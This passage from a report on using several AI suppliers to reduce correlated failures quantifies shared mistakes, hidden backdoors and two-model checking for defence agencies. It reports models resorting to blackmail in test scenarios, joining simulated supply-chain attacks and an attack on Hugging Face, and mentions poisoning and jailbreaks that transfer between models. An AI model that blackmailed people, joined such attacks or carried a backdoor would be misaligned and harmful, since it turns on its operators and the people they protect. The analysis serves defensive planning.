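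The link is consistent but weak. The measure accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation that capability and meaning leave unexplained (−0.216 squared is about 0.05). The corrected rate of shared mistakes fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different, where 0 means that models share mistakes no more often than expected by chance. An agency that picked a very different pair might therefore roughly halve the excess shared mistakes, but some would remain. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing models this way makes a system more reliable, and their models answered questions without the tools or memory of an agent.

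### When different models read the same news

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, September 2026) comes closer to what agents do, because its models took actions. The team gave seven models from four companies 64 scenarios in which they could buy or sell an asset. The team then removed the part of each response explained by the gap between the asset's price and its true value, and measured how closely the remainders matched.

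Models in more capable pairs were more alike, while sharing a developer made no significant difference. The team concludes that two highly capable models from different companies are more correlated than two weak models from the same company. This evidence is weaker than 21 independent pairs would provide, because the pairs come from only seven models and each model appears in six of them.

Averaging the responses of many models removed only about half of the unexplained variation. The variance was 0.021 for a single model, and adding more models could not bring it below 0.010. Averaging an unlimited number of models like these would therefore reduce the variance about as much as averaging two independent ones.

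The team also simulated markets in which each trader was either a copy of one model or a program that traded at random. In every round, all the copies read eight comments claiming that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With neutral comments, every order the models placed moved the price in the right direction. With the misleading comments, the share of orders that did so fell to 68 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When models made all the trades, the average pricing error was five to seven times that of a market with only random traders.

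These markets each contained one model, so they don't directly test a mixture. But the same comments misled models from two companies, so a mixed fleet that read them would have little protection. Ross and colleagues express this by dividing unexplained behaviour into a part shared within a model family, a part due to surroundings common to every agent, and a part particular to each agent. If these make up 50, 20 and 30 per cent of the variance, the correlation is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 between two agents from the same family and 0.2 between two from different families.

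Mixing model families removes the correlation that comes from belonging to the same family, but not the correlation that comes from shared surroundings. Even this may be optimistic, because the formula assumes that different families share only their surroundings, which fits poorly with the finding that capable models from different companies behave alike.

### From mistakes to misconduct

These studies all measure shared mistakes, not shared misconduct. A wrong exam answer or a bad trade reflects what a model has learned about the world. Whether a model leaks a file depends more on its goals, instructions and later training, which may differ more between developers. Misconduct could therefore be less correlated than mistakes across models from different companies, or more correlated if the same event triggers it in every model.

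The misconduct experiments in earlier chapters allow a rough comparison. If two agents in the same situation act independently, the chance that both misbehave is the product of their individual rates.

| Situation | Pair | Chance that both misbehave |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail scenario with a threat and a goal conflict | Two copies of Claude Opus 4 | 92% |
| | Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
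| Simulated supply-chain attack | Two copies of GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.8% |
| | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 | 0% in the test |

In the blackmail scenario, choosing a second developer from another country hardly helps, because almost any model resorts to blackmail. In the supply-chain simulation, all three models come from OpenAI, yet replacing one copy of Astra with Sol makes a joint attack nearly five times less likely. An agency would learn more from how often each model misbehaves in the situation the agency fears than from who developed it.

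The table is a limited guide to two-person checks. The tests recorded whether a model took a harmful action, but a model that would never start an attack might still approve one that another agent presented as routine. Contact between different models can also make them less independent. Copies of two different models joined the July attack on Hugging Face, and they shared a message board.

### One bad model in a hundred

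Suppose each model has a 1 per cent chance of having a hidden flaw or backdoor that compromises all its copies. A fleet that runs on one model then has a 1 per cent chance of total compromise. If two independent models each do half the work, the chance that both are compromised is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent. The chance that at least one is compromised, and therefore at least half the work, is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 per cent. On average, 1 per cent of the work is compromised whether the fleet uses one model or two.

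Correlation between the models quickly reduces the benefit. The formula for a pair of copies also applies to a pair of different models, where ρ measures how much a flaw in one raises the chance of a flaw in the other.

| Correlation between the two models (ρ) | At least half the work compromised | All the work compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.990% | 0.010% |
| 0.1 | 1.891% | 0.109% |
| 0.5 | 1.495% | 0.505% |
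| 1 | 1.000% | 1.000% |

Using two independent models makes total compromise 100 times less likely than using one. If the two models have a correlation of 0.1, total compromise is only nine times less likely, and at 0.5 it is still half as likely as with one model.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the harm the agency fears. If every agent can read the list of informants, one bad model is enough to leak it, and adding a second supplier nearly doubles the risk. But splitting the work between suppliers makes it much less likely that every agent in a headquarters will turn on its operators at once. The agency can limit the damage from a leak by dividing access as well as work, so that each model can read only half the names.

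A second model is more useful as a checker. If it must approve every sensitive action, and a sound checker always recognises a harmful one, a harmful action goes through only when both models are bad. If the models are independent, the chance of that is 0.01 per cent. But the checker also reads the material it checks, so it must be unable to send that material elsewhere. Either model can also stop work by refusing everything, and the chance that at least one is bad is again 1.99 per cent.

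Engineers have accepted that drawback where stopping is safe. Knight and Leveson describe two programs that control the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 and disconnect if they disagree for too long, after which the crew must use backup procedures. On Swedish railways, a disagreement between two programs turns the signals red. An air-defence post may have no comparably safe way to stop, and would need a person who could decide quickly when two models disagreed.

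Mixing models also helps in two ways that don't require full independence. If one model's agents begin to download far more files than the other's on similar work, the difference stands out, whereas a fleet on one model can be compared only with its own past. The agency can also suspend a suspect model and keep half its agents running.

### What a second supplier costs

The agency has to vet each additional model separately, running its millions of trials on each one and repeating them whenever either developer releases an upgrade. It also has to test the models together if one checks the other.

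The second-best model may also be less safe. Suppose the chance of a hidden flaw is 1 per cent for the agency's preferred model and 3 per cent for the alternative. Splitting the work evenly between them raises the average share of compromised work from 1 to 2 per cent. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least half the work is compromised rises from 1 to 3.97 per cent, while the chance that all of it is compromised falls from 1 to 0.03 per cent. Knight and Leveson note that even in hardware, redundancy can make a system less reliable because it adds components that can fail.

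Weak models also make poor checkers because they can fail to recognise correct answers to questions they would have got wrong. Kim and colleagues found that, for this reason, a model acting as judge marked down models more accurate than itself. A checker like that would delay good work, and staff might get used to overruling it. Choosing a stronger checker avoids this, but stronger models share more mistakes, so the agency has to trade competence against independence.

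More suppliers also give an attacker more ways in. Each developer has employees to bribe, training data to poison and an update channel to hijack. An attacker who needs only one compromised agent can choose the weakest of these. If a second model must also approve, the attacker has to defeat both, but researchers have shown that the same jailbreak can work on different models.

### Different instructions and roles

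An agency could try to get some of the same benefit from one model by varying its instructions. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wu and others, which found that a model's outputs on tasks such as writing code remained similar even when prompts and sampling settings changed. But misconduct seems to depend more on instructions than coding style does. In the blackmail experiments, explicit rules cut the rate of blackmail by more than half. Varying instructions may therefore help against a trigger that works through an agent's goals, but it offers little protection against a backdoor that responds to a phrase in the input.

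Giving agents different methods could go further. In *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026) describe an investment system in which 44 agents divide up the work and 21 of them each build a portfolio by a different method. One of the 21 must differ as much as possible from the average of the others without letting quality fall too far. The agents then criticise and vote on the proposed portfolios. The three founded or co-founded a company in this field. They present a single run of the system, which is not enough to show whether its agents make more varied mistakes.

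The design still suggests how an agency might apply Littlewood and Miller's idea to a check on outgoing files. The agent proposing to send a file could read the whole correspondence, while the checker sees only the recipient, the file's classification and a list of people entitled to it. A misleading passage in the correspondence would then never reach the checker. A program with fixed rules could do some of the checking, and it would share no weights with any model.

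### Suppliers in defence

The US defence department already buys from several developers, with three on GenAI.mil and eight companies under agreement for classified networks. But these counts don't show how much of the work each supplier's models do, and most of the agents on GenAI.mil in April probably ran on Google's models alone.

A calculation converts shares of the work into an equivalent number of equal suppliers. If, for example, one developer's models ran 90 per cent of the agents and two others' ran 5 per cent each, the chance that two randomly chosen agents shared a developer would be 0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05², or 81.5 per cent. Dividing 1 by that figure gives the equivalent of 1.2 equal suppliers. The department could work out the real shares from its own logs. It would need to do so for each job, because a portal with a variety of models offers little protection to an office that uses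 one model for both halves of a check.

The department's control over the mixture also depends on who runs the agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those in which several organisations bring their own agents under agreed rules. In the first kind, the department can assign a different model to the checker. When a contractor's agents take part, the department has to write that requirement into the contract and find out which model each product uses.
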